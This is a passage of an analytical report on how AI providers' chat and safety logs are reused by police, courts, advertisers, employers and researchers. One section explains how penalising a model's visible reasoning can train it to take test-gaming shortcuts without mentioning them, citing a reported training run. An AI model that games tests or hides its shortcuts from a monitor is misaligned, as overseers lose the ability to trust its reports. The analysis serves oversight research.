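Anthropic's numbers are much smaller. It reported no requests of any kind for the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received two content requests and 20 non-content requests, and provided data for both content requests and seven of the non-content requests. It also received seven requests to preserve data while investigators obtained the legal papers to demand it. Growth rates mean very little when the counts are this small and start from zero.

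### Why the counts are not a rate of drift

The head of ChatGPT said in August 2025 that its weekly users had quadrupled in a year, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. Non-content requests to OpenAI rose 3.9-fold between late 2024 and late 2025, almost the same increase as in users. Content requests rose 5.8-fold, but from only 13, so chance alone could easily explain the faster growth. There is therefore no good evidence that the police became more interested in the average user that year.

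In the first half of 2026, non-content requests rose 2.8-fold and content requests nearly doubled. This rise is harder to explain, because the number of ChatGPT users is unlikely to have grown nearly as fast. Heavier use may account for some of it, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people come to use the service more often and for a broader range of tasks. But detectives also learn from one another which companies are worth asking, as they seem to have done with Google's Location History. The rise is the best hint of drift in the series. Even so, the content requests' share of the two main types combined fell from 25% to 19%, so the police were mostly asking who owned an account.

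Turning these counts into a rate would require knowing how many investigations could have used a chat log and how many did. OpenAI and Anthropic also don't report whether disclosed conversations came from the user's saved history or from copies that existed only for safety monitoring. The counts also leave out private litigants. OpenAI (2026) published a separate procedure for their subpoenas in April 2026, which suggests that it was receiving enough of them to need one.

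### Searches that start from a prompt

Most requests start with a suspect, but police can also start with a prompt and ask who typed it. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes an American child-safety case in which a suspect shared some ChatGPT prompts with an undercover FBI officer in an anonymous chat, and the government asked OpenAI to identify the user from those prompts. Abdalla considers the request properly limited and notes that it helped solve a disturbing case, but warns that the technique could do harm without safeguards.

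The request was narrow because the officer already had the suspect's exact words. If police investigating a poisoning instead asked for everyone who had discussed a certain toxin in March, the results would include chemistry students and crime novelists, much as a geofence warrant covers everyone who was near a bank. OpenAI's policy requires requests to identify accounts unambiguously, which gives it grounds to refuse such a search, but the company can change its policy and a judge isn't bound by it.

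Oversight logs could make such searches much easier. A provider that has already run a poison classifier over every conversation holds something close to a list of suspects, so the police would not need to guess the right search terms. The FBI's case concerned only prompts in an ordinary account, which are product records. A list of flagged accounts would be a safety-only record, and far more tempting than any single user's conversations.

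### Child-safety reports

AI companies send the authorities far more information through their own reports than in response to police requests. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearing house that passes them to the police. That is more than 800 reports for every content request OpenAI received in the same period.

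OpenAI sent 947 child exploitation reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. A fourfold rise in users can't by itself explain a 79-fold rise in reports. *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* also attributes the increase to new ways of uploading images and to OpenAI's investment in its capacity to review reports. NCMEC points to the 2024 REPORT Act, which requires platforms to report online enticement and child sex trafficking as well as abuse material.

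The number of reports also differs from the number of offenders, because OpenAI says it may send several reports about one user or one image, and it counts follow-up reports on serious cases. Anthropic publishes a different measure, the number of pieces of content it reported, which makes comparison difficult. Anthropic's figure was 5,005 for the second half of 2025, and OpenAI's was 126,226 for the first half of 2026.

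None of this is function creep. Companies scan for abuse material in order to find and report it, and American law requires them to report what they find. The REPORT Act widened that duty, but Congress did so openly, and the purpose is still to protect children. The figures could mislead if someone added child-safety reports to police requests and called the total "chats given to the police". The total would show a huge increase, but nearly all of it came from scanning software used for its intended purpose.

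### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Over several days Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence, according to The Decoder's summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI decided that the messages did not show a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", banned the account and did not contact the police.

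Van Rootselaar opened a second account, and OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed it. On 10 February 2026, at age 18, she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Around two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI discovered the second account after her name became public and gave it to the police.

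Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa. Two days after the meeting, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to the minister for AI that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria some months earlier. Reviewers could now refer someone who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. She also promised the Canadian police a direct point of contact.

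In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter, which Fortune (2026) published in part. The families of seven victims sued the same month, and people who were present at the shooting filed 30 more complaints in September. Their central allegation, reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), is that OpenAI's own investigators found a credible threat and recommended calling the police, but the team responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI says this is false. Its chief strategy officer said that the head of that team had no part in the decision and that public relations did not influence it.

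The lawsuits then exposed the conversations. OpenAI asked the court to keep the logs sealed. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI had not given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in access, and ordered the release of most of them on 8 December. According to The Canadian Press, she thought a blanket seal was particularly inappropriate because the press had already reported many of the exchanges. She held back conversations about making weapons and explosives, but refused to redact possible sexual content involving a minor because a central issue in the case was how ChatGPT had responded to a self-described minor with mental health problems.

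Corley also noted that neither the police nor the government of British Columbia had asked for secrecy, and that nobody in the province had asserted a privacy interest. The person with the most obvious interest was dead. OpenAI could argue on her behalf, but as the defendant it would look self-serving if it asked for secrecy in her name. Other users whose chats end up in a lawsuit against a provider may have the same problem.

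### Function creep or a disputed threshold

If OpenAI had called the police in June 2025, it would not have been using the log for a new purpose. According to O'Leary's letter, the human review decided whether the user had broken the rules and whether the account "warranted referral to law enforcement". OpenAI might describe its procedures generously to defend itself, but the plaintiffs, who have every reason to contradict it, also allege that its investigators considered referral and recommended it. Both sides agree that referral was an option, but they disagree about who made the decision and whether it was right.

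So the June decision involved a dispute over a threshold within an existing purpose. But users may not have known about this purpose. An OpenAI post covered by Gizmodo explained that reviewers could report imminent threats to the police, but it appeared later in the summer of 2025, amid coverage of a murder-suicide in Connecticut.

The looser criteria are more troubling than the June decision. They keep the same purpose but lower the threshold for acting on it, so they resemble what Naarttijärvi calls a safeguard rollback. For some months, users also had no way of knowing that OpenAI had changed the criteria. O'Leary dated the change only to "several months ago", and Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer repeated questions about when it took effect.

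A safeguard can also be too strict. If reviewers had to wait until a user named a target, a weapon and a date, they would miss most people who are planning an attack. OpenAI consulted experts in mental health and policing before it changed its rule. By April it had published the result in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which describes automated flagging, review by trained staff, deeper investigation of the most serious cases, and referral where there is an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Users can now at least read the standard. It would be function creep if OpenAI began to refer people for drug offences or tax fraud that its reviewers happened to notice, or to run searches at the request of its new police contacts.

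### The arguments for and against referral

One argument for referral is that a ban does very little to stop a person who intends to kill. Van Rootselaar opened another account after being banned. In June 2025 OpenAI may have been the only institution that had seen these messages, and it could have given the police eight months' warning. The police could have visited the house and asked about guns, which OpenAI could not do. Nobody can know whether they would have prevented the shooting, though David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, believes that somebody could have. People also accept that a therapist who hears a serious threat against someone may have to break confidentiality, and it would be odd to hold a chatbot company to a stricter duty of silence.

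Eby wants a national standard with a minimum threshold for reporting, because he doesn't trust companies to set their own. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, also opposes self-regulation because, he says, the only people looking at the safety systems are those who profit from them. Their argument should appeal to many privacy advocates too, since a legislature would have to debate the threshold in public.

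The main difficulty with referral is that attackers are so rare. Take a hypothetical company with 500 million users, 50 of whom are really planning an attack, and suppose its reviewers can apply a strict rule or a looser one.

| Rule | Attackers referred | Innocent users referred | Referrals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Looser | 35 | 165 | 18% |

The looser rule finds 15 more attackers but also refers 135 more innocent users to the police, or nine for each attacker. Most people would readily accept this tradeoff if a referral led to a polite visit from an officer. It seems much worse if armed officers arrive at the home of someone in a mental health crisis, or if the user lives in a country where the police treat a dissident's anger as a plot.

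OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, more than the number of content requests it received in the first six months of the year. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not give the countries involved, the number of arrests or any earlier figure for comparison. A referral also gives the user less protection than a request does. A judge has to approve a warrant, and OpenAI promises to notify users of government demands where it can. When OpenAI goes to the police itself, no judge has reviewed the evidence, and the promise of notice doesn't apply because there was no government demand.

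OpenAI cites a case from Brazil as evidence that referrals work. According to press reports that Rijo summarises, OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. Police arrested the man and held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies the charge and objects that OpenAI supplied the man's prompts without ChatGPT's replies.

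If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. But the lawyer's objection is serious whether or not his client is guilty. Data minimisation normally protects users, but in this case it could hurt one, because a court that has only half of a conversation can't tell whether "I would do it at night" answers a question about a character in a story or about the user's own plans.

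With hindsight, OpenAI should have referred the Tumbler Ridge account to the police, and the company agrees. Judging its referral threshold as a whole is much harder, because that depends on what happened to the other people it referred or decided not to refer. OpenAI has promised a community safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including those outcomes. The company is mostly under pressure to refer more people, because families can sue if it fails to give a warning, while someone it wrongly reports may never learn why the police came.

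### The New York Times and the deleted chats

The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI affected users whom no one suspected of anything. The newspaper sued for copyright infringement in December 2023 and later argued that OpenAI was deleting conversations that might show ChatGPT reproducing its articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output data it would otherwise have deleted, including data that users had asked it to delete.

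The order covered ChatGPT's free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, along with API customers who did not have zero data retention, but not the Enterprise and Edu plans. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, though OpenAI still had to store some of the data it had already set aside.

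This was an unpleasant surprise for users who had deleted chats, but those chats had started as product records. Temporary chats and API abuse logs are different because OpenAI stores them for safety. Without monitoring, much of this text would not have been there for the court to preserve. It is the clearest example in these cases of safety monitoring itself exposing people's words to a use unrelated to safety. The exposure was mostly a risk, though, because preserving a conversation does not mean that anyone reads it.

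The later order to produce 20 million conversations concerned a different set of chats, dating from December 2022 to November 2024. These predated the preservation order, so they came from ordinary saved history. OpenAI had proposed a sample of that size when the newspapers wanted 120 million, but it then asked to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant results. Wang refused in November 2025 and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. Stein upheld the decision in January 2026.

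OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. Even by that estimate, up to 2,000 conversations might be relevant. The rest could also matter, because they are needed to work out how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles, which bears on OpenAI's fair use defence. The newspapers therefore had a reasonable claim to a random sample, but it is less clear that the sample had to be so large. Removing names also does little to protect a user who has described their divorce, employer and home town in one conversation.

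The users had no real say in what happened to their logs. Some tried to intervene against the preservation order, but Wang denied their requests. OpenAI argued for their privacy, but it had its own reasons to keep the logs from the newspapers and the Tumbler Ridge logs sealed.

### *United States v. Heppner*

Bradley Heppner, a businessman facing federal fraud charges in New York, used Anthropic's Claude to prepare documents about his defence and then shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents found about thirty of the documents when they searched his home. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney–client privilege did not protect them, because Claude is not a lawyer and the conversations were not confidential. He also held that the protection for lawyers' trial preparation did not apply, because Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to make the documents.

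The agents took the documents from Heppner, not from Anthropic, so the case did not involve an oversight log. It still matters to monitoring because Rakoff thought the conversations were not confidential partly on the basis of Anthropic's privacy policy, in which the company told users that it could train on their conversations and disclose them to the authorities. A provider that is candid about possible disclosure may therefore weaken its users' claim that they expected privacy. This is awkward for anyone who hopes that clearer notices will make monitoring more trustworthy.

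### Which records were involved

The table classifies each episode by the kind of record and by whether the use was new.

| Episode | Kind of record | Use beyond the original purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Government requests | Probably mostly product records | Usually, under legal compulsion |
| FBI search by prompt | Product | Yes, under legal compulsion |
| Child-safety reports | Both | No |
| Tumbler Ridge, review in June 2025 | Both | No, but the threshold later fell |
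| Tumbler Ridge, logs unsealed | Both | Yes, by court order |
| New York Times, preservation | Both | Yes, by court order |
| New York Times, production | Product | Yes, by court order |
| *Heppner* | Product, from the user's own copies | Yes, after a search |

Tumbler Ridge is the hardest case to classify. The first account's conversations began as product records, while the flag and any reviewer notes existed only because of monitoring. After OpenAI banned the account, its owner could no longer use the chat history, so if the company kept any text, it probably did so for safety or legal reasons. The second account's conversations were ordinary product records until after the shooting, because OpenAI's monitoring had not connected that account to the first.

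## Company documents: reuse of logs by AI developers and employers

AI companies can also use conversations for new purposes without a court order. Their privacy policies set out the uses they allow themselves, but a company may never use a power it has reserved, or it may do something its terms don't mention, as Twitter did for six years. Published research, product documentation and tests by outsiders are better evidence of what companies actually do, although companies choose what to publish.

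### Flagged chats and the training opt-out

People who use Claude on a personal account can turn off a setting that lets Anthropic train its models on their chats. But if Anthropic's systems flag a chat for safety review, the privacy policy in force since July 2026 still lets the company use it for "model improvement", to detect harmful content, enforce its rules or advance AI safety research.

There is a good argument for this exception. If the opt-out covered flagged chats, a fraudster could easily keep their methods out of the training data, and Anthropic would have to train its misuse classifiers mostly on chats from people who weren't misusing the model.

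Many users whose chats are flagged after they opted out of training may have done nothing wrong. Suppose that users who have opted out hold a million chats, of which 1,000 break the rules. A classifier catches 900 of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, or 4,995 chats. About 85% of the flagged chats would then be harmless. The users who wrote them have the strongest complaint about reuse, but their chats would also do the most to help engineers prevent the same mistake, because they show where the classifier goes wrong.

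Whether this training serves the same purpose as monitoring depends on what the company trains. As with the Lyon clinic's session, training a misuse classifier stays close to the original purpose, unlike training a better general model. Training Claude to refuse similar requests falls in between because it aims to prevent the same harm but changes the product as well as the monitoring.

Anthropic's stated uses for flagged chats have broadened. An archived version of its policy allowed Anthropic to use them to improve how it detects violations and enforces its rules, including by training models for its Trust and Safety team. The current policy adds safety research, which could cover a great deal. Anthropic's notice on model training is broader still. It lists flagged chats as a source of training material alongside public web pages and purchased datasets, and Anthropic says it may use any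 of this material at every stage from pre-training, in which a model learns the general patterns of language, to published research.

A version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* from before the 2025 changes already provided for training "internal generative models" on flagged text, so this is less clearly a case of drift than it looks. The text was first separated from the user's ID, though Anthropic could reconnect the two to enforce its rules. The training notice also refers registered users to the privacy policy for how the company uses their information, so the policy's narrower wording may still apply to them. A user would have to compare several documents to work out what Anthropic may do with a flagged chat, and might still be unsure.

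Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, which summarises the changes since December 2024, doesn't mention the added words about safety research. Adding a few words to an exception without announcing it is close to the kind of change Koops had in mind. Nobody outside the company knows whether the added words changed what its engineers do.

This permission clearly covers safety-only records, because Anthropic can keep flagged text long after it would otherwise have deleted it. In explaining its training setting, Anthropic promises that chats deleted by the user will not train future models, but it doesn't say whether this includes flagged chats.

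Anthropic has lengthened some retention periods and shortened others. According to an earlier statement, *Data input controls and audit*, the company kept flagged text from business customers for 90 days. It now keeps that text for up to two years. It has also since cut the ordinary limit for consumer chats from 90 days to 30 for people who don't allow training, and the limit for feedback from ten years to five. The longer period for flagged business text matters most here because it weakened a safeguard on an oversight log without changing the log's purpose.

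### Anthropic's 2025 training terms

Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic trained on an ordinary consumer chat only if the user had opted in. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (August 2025) announced that the company would train on new and resumed chats and coding sessions from its Free, Pro and Max plans if users allowed it, and would keep that data for five years instead of 30 days. The changes did not affect business, government, education or API customers.

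Anthropic described this as giving users a choice, while Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are accurate. Existing users saw a pop-up and had to choose by 8 October to keep using Claude, which is far more notice than most policy changes get. But Anthropic had set the switch to "on", as eMarketer pointed out, and many people who are interrupted by a pop-up will click whatever closes it.

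Anthropic gave safety as one of its reasons, saying that more data would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. It also said the data would make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. The safety reason is plausible but doesn't fully explain the policy. A company that only wanted a better misuse classifier would have little use for five years of ordinary chats, because a sample would provide enough examples of harmless text.

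The announcement concerns product records. Anthropic excludes Incognito chats, which do not appear in the user's history, and the announcement does not involve text that the company held only for safety. Because Anthropic told every user, the change also falls outside Koops's definition of function creep.

Keeping chats for training made Anthropic's archive much larger and longer-lived, and so more attractive to other people. If we assume, purely for illustration, an average of one new demand every five years, the chance that a record faces at least one demand rises from 1.6% if it is kept for 30 days to 63% if it is kept for five years. Anthropic removes identifying details from the chats it keeps for training, which should make them less useful to someone looking for a particular person's chats, such as a divorce lawyer. This would do less to deter someone who wanted a large sample, as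 the newspapers did from OpenAI.

A user who later changes their mind can stop future training on their chats, but Anthropic can't remove them from a model it has already trained. Deleting a log after a short time protects people only if nobody has already turned it into something more permanent, such as a trained model.

### Research on how people use chatbots

In December 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a system in which Claude summarises conversations and groups the summaries by topic, so that staff can study patterns without reading individual chats. Anthropic presented it partly as a safety tool. It had helped the company find a network of accounts mass-producing spam for search engines and look for unexpected risks around that year's American election.

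In February 2025 Anthropic used Clio for economic research. For the first edition of its Economic Index, researchers matched about a million conversations from Free and Pro accounts to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. More than a third of the conversations involved computing and mathematical work.

Anthropic had said from the start that Clio was also for learning how people use Claude, and the first Clio paper included a ranking of common uses. It would therefore be misleading to say that a safety tool became a market research tool within two months. The conversations were product records. The findings concern occupations, so they can't embarrass any individual, and they are useful to people outside Anthropic who want to know which jobs AI is changing.

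A later edition, from September 2025, is harder to classify because it added about a million records of business customers' use of the API. Businesses that build software on Claude usually keep their own history, so they have little need for the copy that Anthropic normally holds for up to 30 days. If Anthropic keeps that copy to monitor abuse, as OpenAI does with its own, the index used nearly safety-only records for a purpose unrelated to safety. Anthropic doesn't give a reason for the 30 days, so it's unclear whether this counts as reuse of safety records. It also seems to be among the least harmful kinds of secondary use.

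Anthropic's older privacy policy already allowed it to use aggregated or de-identified data to "conduct research" and "study user behavior". The company added research on the societal impacts of AI to its stated purposes only in July 2026, some 17 months after the first index. Its summary of that month's changes mentions studies that users choose to join but not this addition.

OpenAI published a study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, in September 2025. Its economists and academic co-authors used software to classify messages from more than a million conversations, without reading the messages themselves. They found that around 70% of use was unrelated to work. The study excluded deleted chats, banned accounts, and people who had opted out of model training. The first two exclusions removed much of the material that OpenAI might have been holding only for safety.

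For about 130,000 users, the researchers also compared messages with outside data on jobs and education, using a restricted system that released results only for groups. This goes further than counting topics, because someone who agrees to let OpenAI train on a chat about a spreadsheet might not expect anyone to connect it with their occupation, even if no researcher sees any individual user's connection.

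The two studies are better evidence than a policy because they document actual reuse. They also show that researchers can learn a lot from conversations without giving anyone a reason to look up a particular user. They do not cover internal analyses that the companies chose not to publish.

### Advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The advertisements appear on the Free and Go plans but not on the more expensive personal plans or on business or school accounts.

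Someone who asks ChatGPT for help choosing a mattress may see a mattress advertisement below the answer. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company uses the current conversation to choose advertisements even if the user has turned personalisation off. With personalisation on, it can also use past chats, saved memories and the user's earlier reactions to advertisements. Free users can avoid the advertisements if they accept fewer messages a day and lose some tools.

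OpenAI doesn't give the conversations to advertisers. Southern (2026) explains in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that OpenAI's software writes a search query from the chat and matches advertisements to it, and that advertisers can't see the query. But OpenAI has still found a commercial use for what users typed.

European rules appear to have made a difference. Cornelißen's *ChatGPT-Werbung* (2026) reports that, under OpenAI's EU privacy policy, personalised advertising, including the use of past chats, requires consent, while OpenAI relies on its legitimate interest for advertising based on the current chat. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* also describes a choice that users see before personalised advertisements begin.

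The news site 404 Media tested OpenAI's advertising system by buying its own advertisements. It found that advertisers could upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, which OpenAI would match to ChatGPT users. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026), OpenAI replied that it usually deletes the files within 24 hours and requires at least 25,000 matched users before an advertiser can target a list. The test concerned what advertisers upload, so it can't show whether OpenAI matches the lists to details that people gave for security, as Twitter did.

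No public document shows OpenAI choosing an advertisement on the basis of a misuse flag. Temporary chats, the clearest example of text that OpenAI keeps only for safety, carry no advertisements at all. But two safety functions have moved close to the advertising system:

- OpenAI keeps advertisements away from conversations about subjects such as hacking, weapons, self-harm and grief. To do that, it has to assess what each conversation is about. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) does not specify whether the advertising system makes its own assessment or reads scores that the safety classifiers have already produced.
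- OpenAI uses age prediction to avoid showing advertisements to children. It developed this software to give teenagers a safer version of ChatGPT, and the prediction draws on the topics people discuss and the times of day when they use the service.

Both uses protect people, and a suicidal user should not be shown advertisements. But they also put a judgment about someone's vulnerability alongside a system that makes money by timing advertisements. Using that judgment to choose a later time to advertise to the same person would require no new data. OpenAI's policies forbid placing advertisements in vulnerable conversations, and there is no sign that it has used the judgment this way.

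Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose what they see elsewhere, according to Proton's *Meta is using private AI chats for ads* (2025). Proton sells a rival assistant and has a reason to alarm people, but other sources agree on the basic fact. Zoltan's *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (2026) describes the same use of chats for advertising on Facebook and Instagram. A working group at Japan's communications ministry, which examined four large platforms in 2026, reported that Meta does this with users aged 18 and over, according to 日本時事新聞's *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用 総務省WG、大手4社の利用者情報の点検結果まとめる* (2026).

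Meta announced about two and a half months in advance that it would use Meta AI chats for advertising, and said it would exclude conversations about subjects such as religion, health or politics. At launch, it offered no setting to keep chats out of advertising altogether. A person who discussed hiking boots with the assistant could therefore see ads for them on Instagram, where the connection to the chat is much less obvious than when an ad appears below the assistant's answer. These are again product records, and no records kept only for safety appear to be involved.

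Neither Claude nor the Gemini app showed advertisements in early December 2026, though Zoltan notes that Google was hiring someone to bring them to Gemini. Anthropic repeated in July that Claude would remain ad-free. In the same update, it said that it tailors recommendations about its own services to users, which is a mild form of advertising.

### Employers and staff appraisal

There seems to be no published case of an employer keeping AI logs for security or compliance and then using them to appraise staff. The earlier examples of a clinic owner looking up a manager's misuse score are hypothetical.

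Some employers judge staff partly by how much they use AI. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that the head of Microsoft's developer division had asked managers to consider employees' use of AI tools when assessing them. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Accenture was tracking how often some senior staff logged in to its AI tools and would consider this in promotions. Usage may be a poor measure of someone's work, but neither company was putting a security log to a new use. Both wanted staff to use AI more and collected the figures to find out whether they did.

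The lack of known cases is weak evidence that managers don't use AI logs in appraisals. Appraisals are private, and an employee who gets a poor one may never learn which records the manager read. Lawsuits would reveal some cases, but most people don't sue over a disappointing review. Businesses have also only recently started using AI agents, so disputes about the agents' logs may not have reached a court yet.

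Employers can already retrieve employees' prompts with tools such as Microsoft's Copilot search for administrators. A manager who starts with a count of log-ins and finds it uninformative could ask the compliance team for the prompts. Employers may also be able to reach accounts that look personal. Under Anthropic's current policy, if someone signs up with an employer's email address, Anthropic may link the account to the employer's account.

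Safety scores would be particularly bad data for performance appraisals. A misuse classifier will flag an employee whose job is to test the company's defences every week, but it will always miss a colleague who leaks a client list by email. If staff learned that flags affected their pay, careful employees would stop asking the assistant whether a suspicious file was dangerous, and the security team would lose the reports it most needs.

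### When the log becomes a training signal

A company can train an AI model on the results of monitoring it, a kind of log reuse with no real equivalent for fingerprints or phone numbers. The log then affects the behaviour it is supposed to record, and the model may learn to produce cleaner records without behaving any better.

Suppose a coding model earns 1 point in training whenever its program passes a set of tests. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time. A shortcut, such as code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, always passes. A monitor reads the model's written reasoning and deducts 2 points if it mentions a shortcut. An honest attempt then scores 0.6 points on average, a shortcut mentioned in the reasoning scores −1, and an unmentioned shortcut scores 1. Training therefore pushes the model towards the unmentioned shortcut. Raising the penalty to 20 points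 would make no difference, because it applies only when the reasoning mentions a shortcut.

But if the company also checks the programs, catches half of the unmentioned shortcuts and deducts the same 2 points for each, those shortcuts are worth 0 on average and the honest attempt scores higher. This process doesn't require the model to intend to deceive anyone.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google disclosed a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the accompanying safety report. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2%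 to 36.4%.

If a model took 100 shortcuts at the start of the run and the total grew by 26%, in line with those features, the number of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning would rise from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned would fall from 89 to 80. A reviewer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would report a modest improvement, and one who searched the log for telltale words would report a dramatic one, even though the model would be taking more shortcuts than before.

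This was one small run that Google did not use for any released model, and the 26% is an indirect measure. But mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the reasoning visible, so the penalty probably caused the fall. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

This problem arises when the monitored model gets a better score for leaving less evidence. Training a separate classifier on flagged chats doesn't create it by itself, because the log doesn't record the classifier's behaviour. A company can still use its logs to find a fault and correct it by other means, provided that it can check the model's behaviour with a method that played no part in the training.

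Most other forms of reuse expose the people in the log but leave the log accurate. This form can make monitoring less useful to them even if their privacy is fully protected. In the acceptance condition used earlier, the benefit b would shrink while the costs stayed the same. Users would be unlikely to notice because the records would appear to improve.

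## Surveys and experiments on willingness to be monitored

People can't object to a new use of their conversations if they don't know about it, and many chatbot users don't even know about the ordinary uses. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 people in the UK in the summer of 2024 who used a chatbot at least once a week. 54% did not know companies could train models on their data, and only 14% knew they could opt out.

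DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots*, based on a June 2026 survey of 1,944 American adults, describes similar gaps in knowledge. Only 25% knew that courts or the police could subpoena chats, and 43% knew none of six basic facts, including that a company's employees can review conversations. DuckDuckGo markets itself as the private alternative, so it has a reason to publicise such results, but the British survey had similar findings. None of the six facts concerned safety-only records, which are surely even less familiar.

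Knowing more about data practices might not change people's attitudes or behaviour much. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who confide in chatbots about their mental health, those who knew more were not reliably more worried or more careful. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises research on chatbots in group chats, where even highly aware users typically kept using them because they were useful. Still, several people in *Engagement-Optimized Care* had chosen Claude over ChatGPT because of Anthropic's privacy promises, so a promise of limited use can win some customers.

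### Trust, use and approval

Trust in the operator, willingness to use the service, and approval of monitoring as a policy are separate attitudes, though studies of monitoring often merge them. For example, a person can distrust OpenAI, use ChatGPT every day, and want a law that makes the company report violent users.

People confide in chatbots more than their stated trust in AI companies would suggest. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 14% of respondents mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect their data, yet 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they kept from a close friend, a parent or a medical professional. One in ten of the 5,119 American adults surveyed by Pew Research Center (2026) in February used chatbots for emotional support. According to The Next Web (2026), 71% of respondents in Pew's polling agreed that AI would make personal data less secure.

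*The value of social interactions and incentives* surveyed 3,839 people in Singapore about TraceTogether. Of those surveyed, about 64% believed that the data was secure, 77% were willing to use the app or token, and 57% were using it. So at least 13% were willing to use the system without believing that its data was secure. A company could not treat these people as trusting its system just because they used it.

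### Whether chatbot users care about the purpose

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing how purpose affects people's views on the use of AI logs, in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. They showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which someone had shared the user's ChatGPT conversations with an outside organisation. Seven details varied randomly, including the recipient, the purpose, and whether the user had agreed. Participants rated how appropriate the sharing was from 0 to 100.

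In this vignette study, neither the recipient nor the purpose mattered a great deal, although Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, on which the study is based, predicts that the recipient should. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Change to the scenario | Effect on appropriateness, in points | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising, instead of improving users' experience with AI | −0.7 | −3.0 to 1.6 |
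| Fighting terrorism, instead of improving users' experience | −1.4 | −3.6 to 0.8 |
| Training future models, instead of improving users' experience | −0.4 | −2.7 to 1.9 |
| Studying AI's risks to society, instead of improving users' experience | 0.4 | −1.7 to 2.5 |
| Government agency as recipient, instead of a hospital | −0.2 | −2.4 to 1.9 |
| User not informed, instead of asked in advance | −4.2 | −5.6 to −2.7 |
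| Personal details left in, instead of removed | −2.0 | −3.2 to −0.9 |

The ranges are narrow enough to make it unlikely that advertising lowered the average rating by more than about three points. Even the effect of secrecy was modest compared with the spread of individual ratings, which had a standard deviation of about 31. The published table contains at least one mistake (two of its figures for location exactly repeat figures for recipients), which is a reason for some caution about the decimals.

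Participants rated even the most careful version below the neutral point of 50. It averaged about 41, with a hospital as recipient, consent in advance, anonymised text and no personal details. Perhaps people stop caring who receives their conversations once a company has shared them with anyone. That would explain why the study found no effect of purpose, but it would also limit how far the results apply to oversight logs, which usually stay with the provider.

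The same participants did seem to care about purpose when Tran and colleagues asked about it directly. On another 100-point scale, their willingness to let a chatbot use their chat history averaged 63 for more personal answers, 47 for improving product recommendations, and 27 for making their social media posts more popular. These uses offered different benefits, so the differences may not be due to purpose alone. But a 36-point gap is hard to explain if people have no views about purpose, and I would not conclude from the vignettes that a provider can safely use its logs for advertising.

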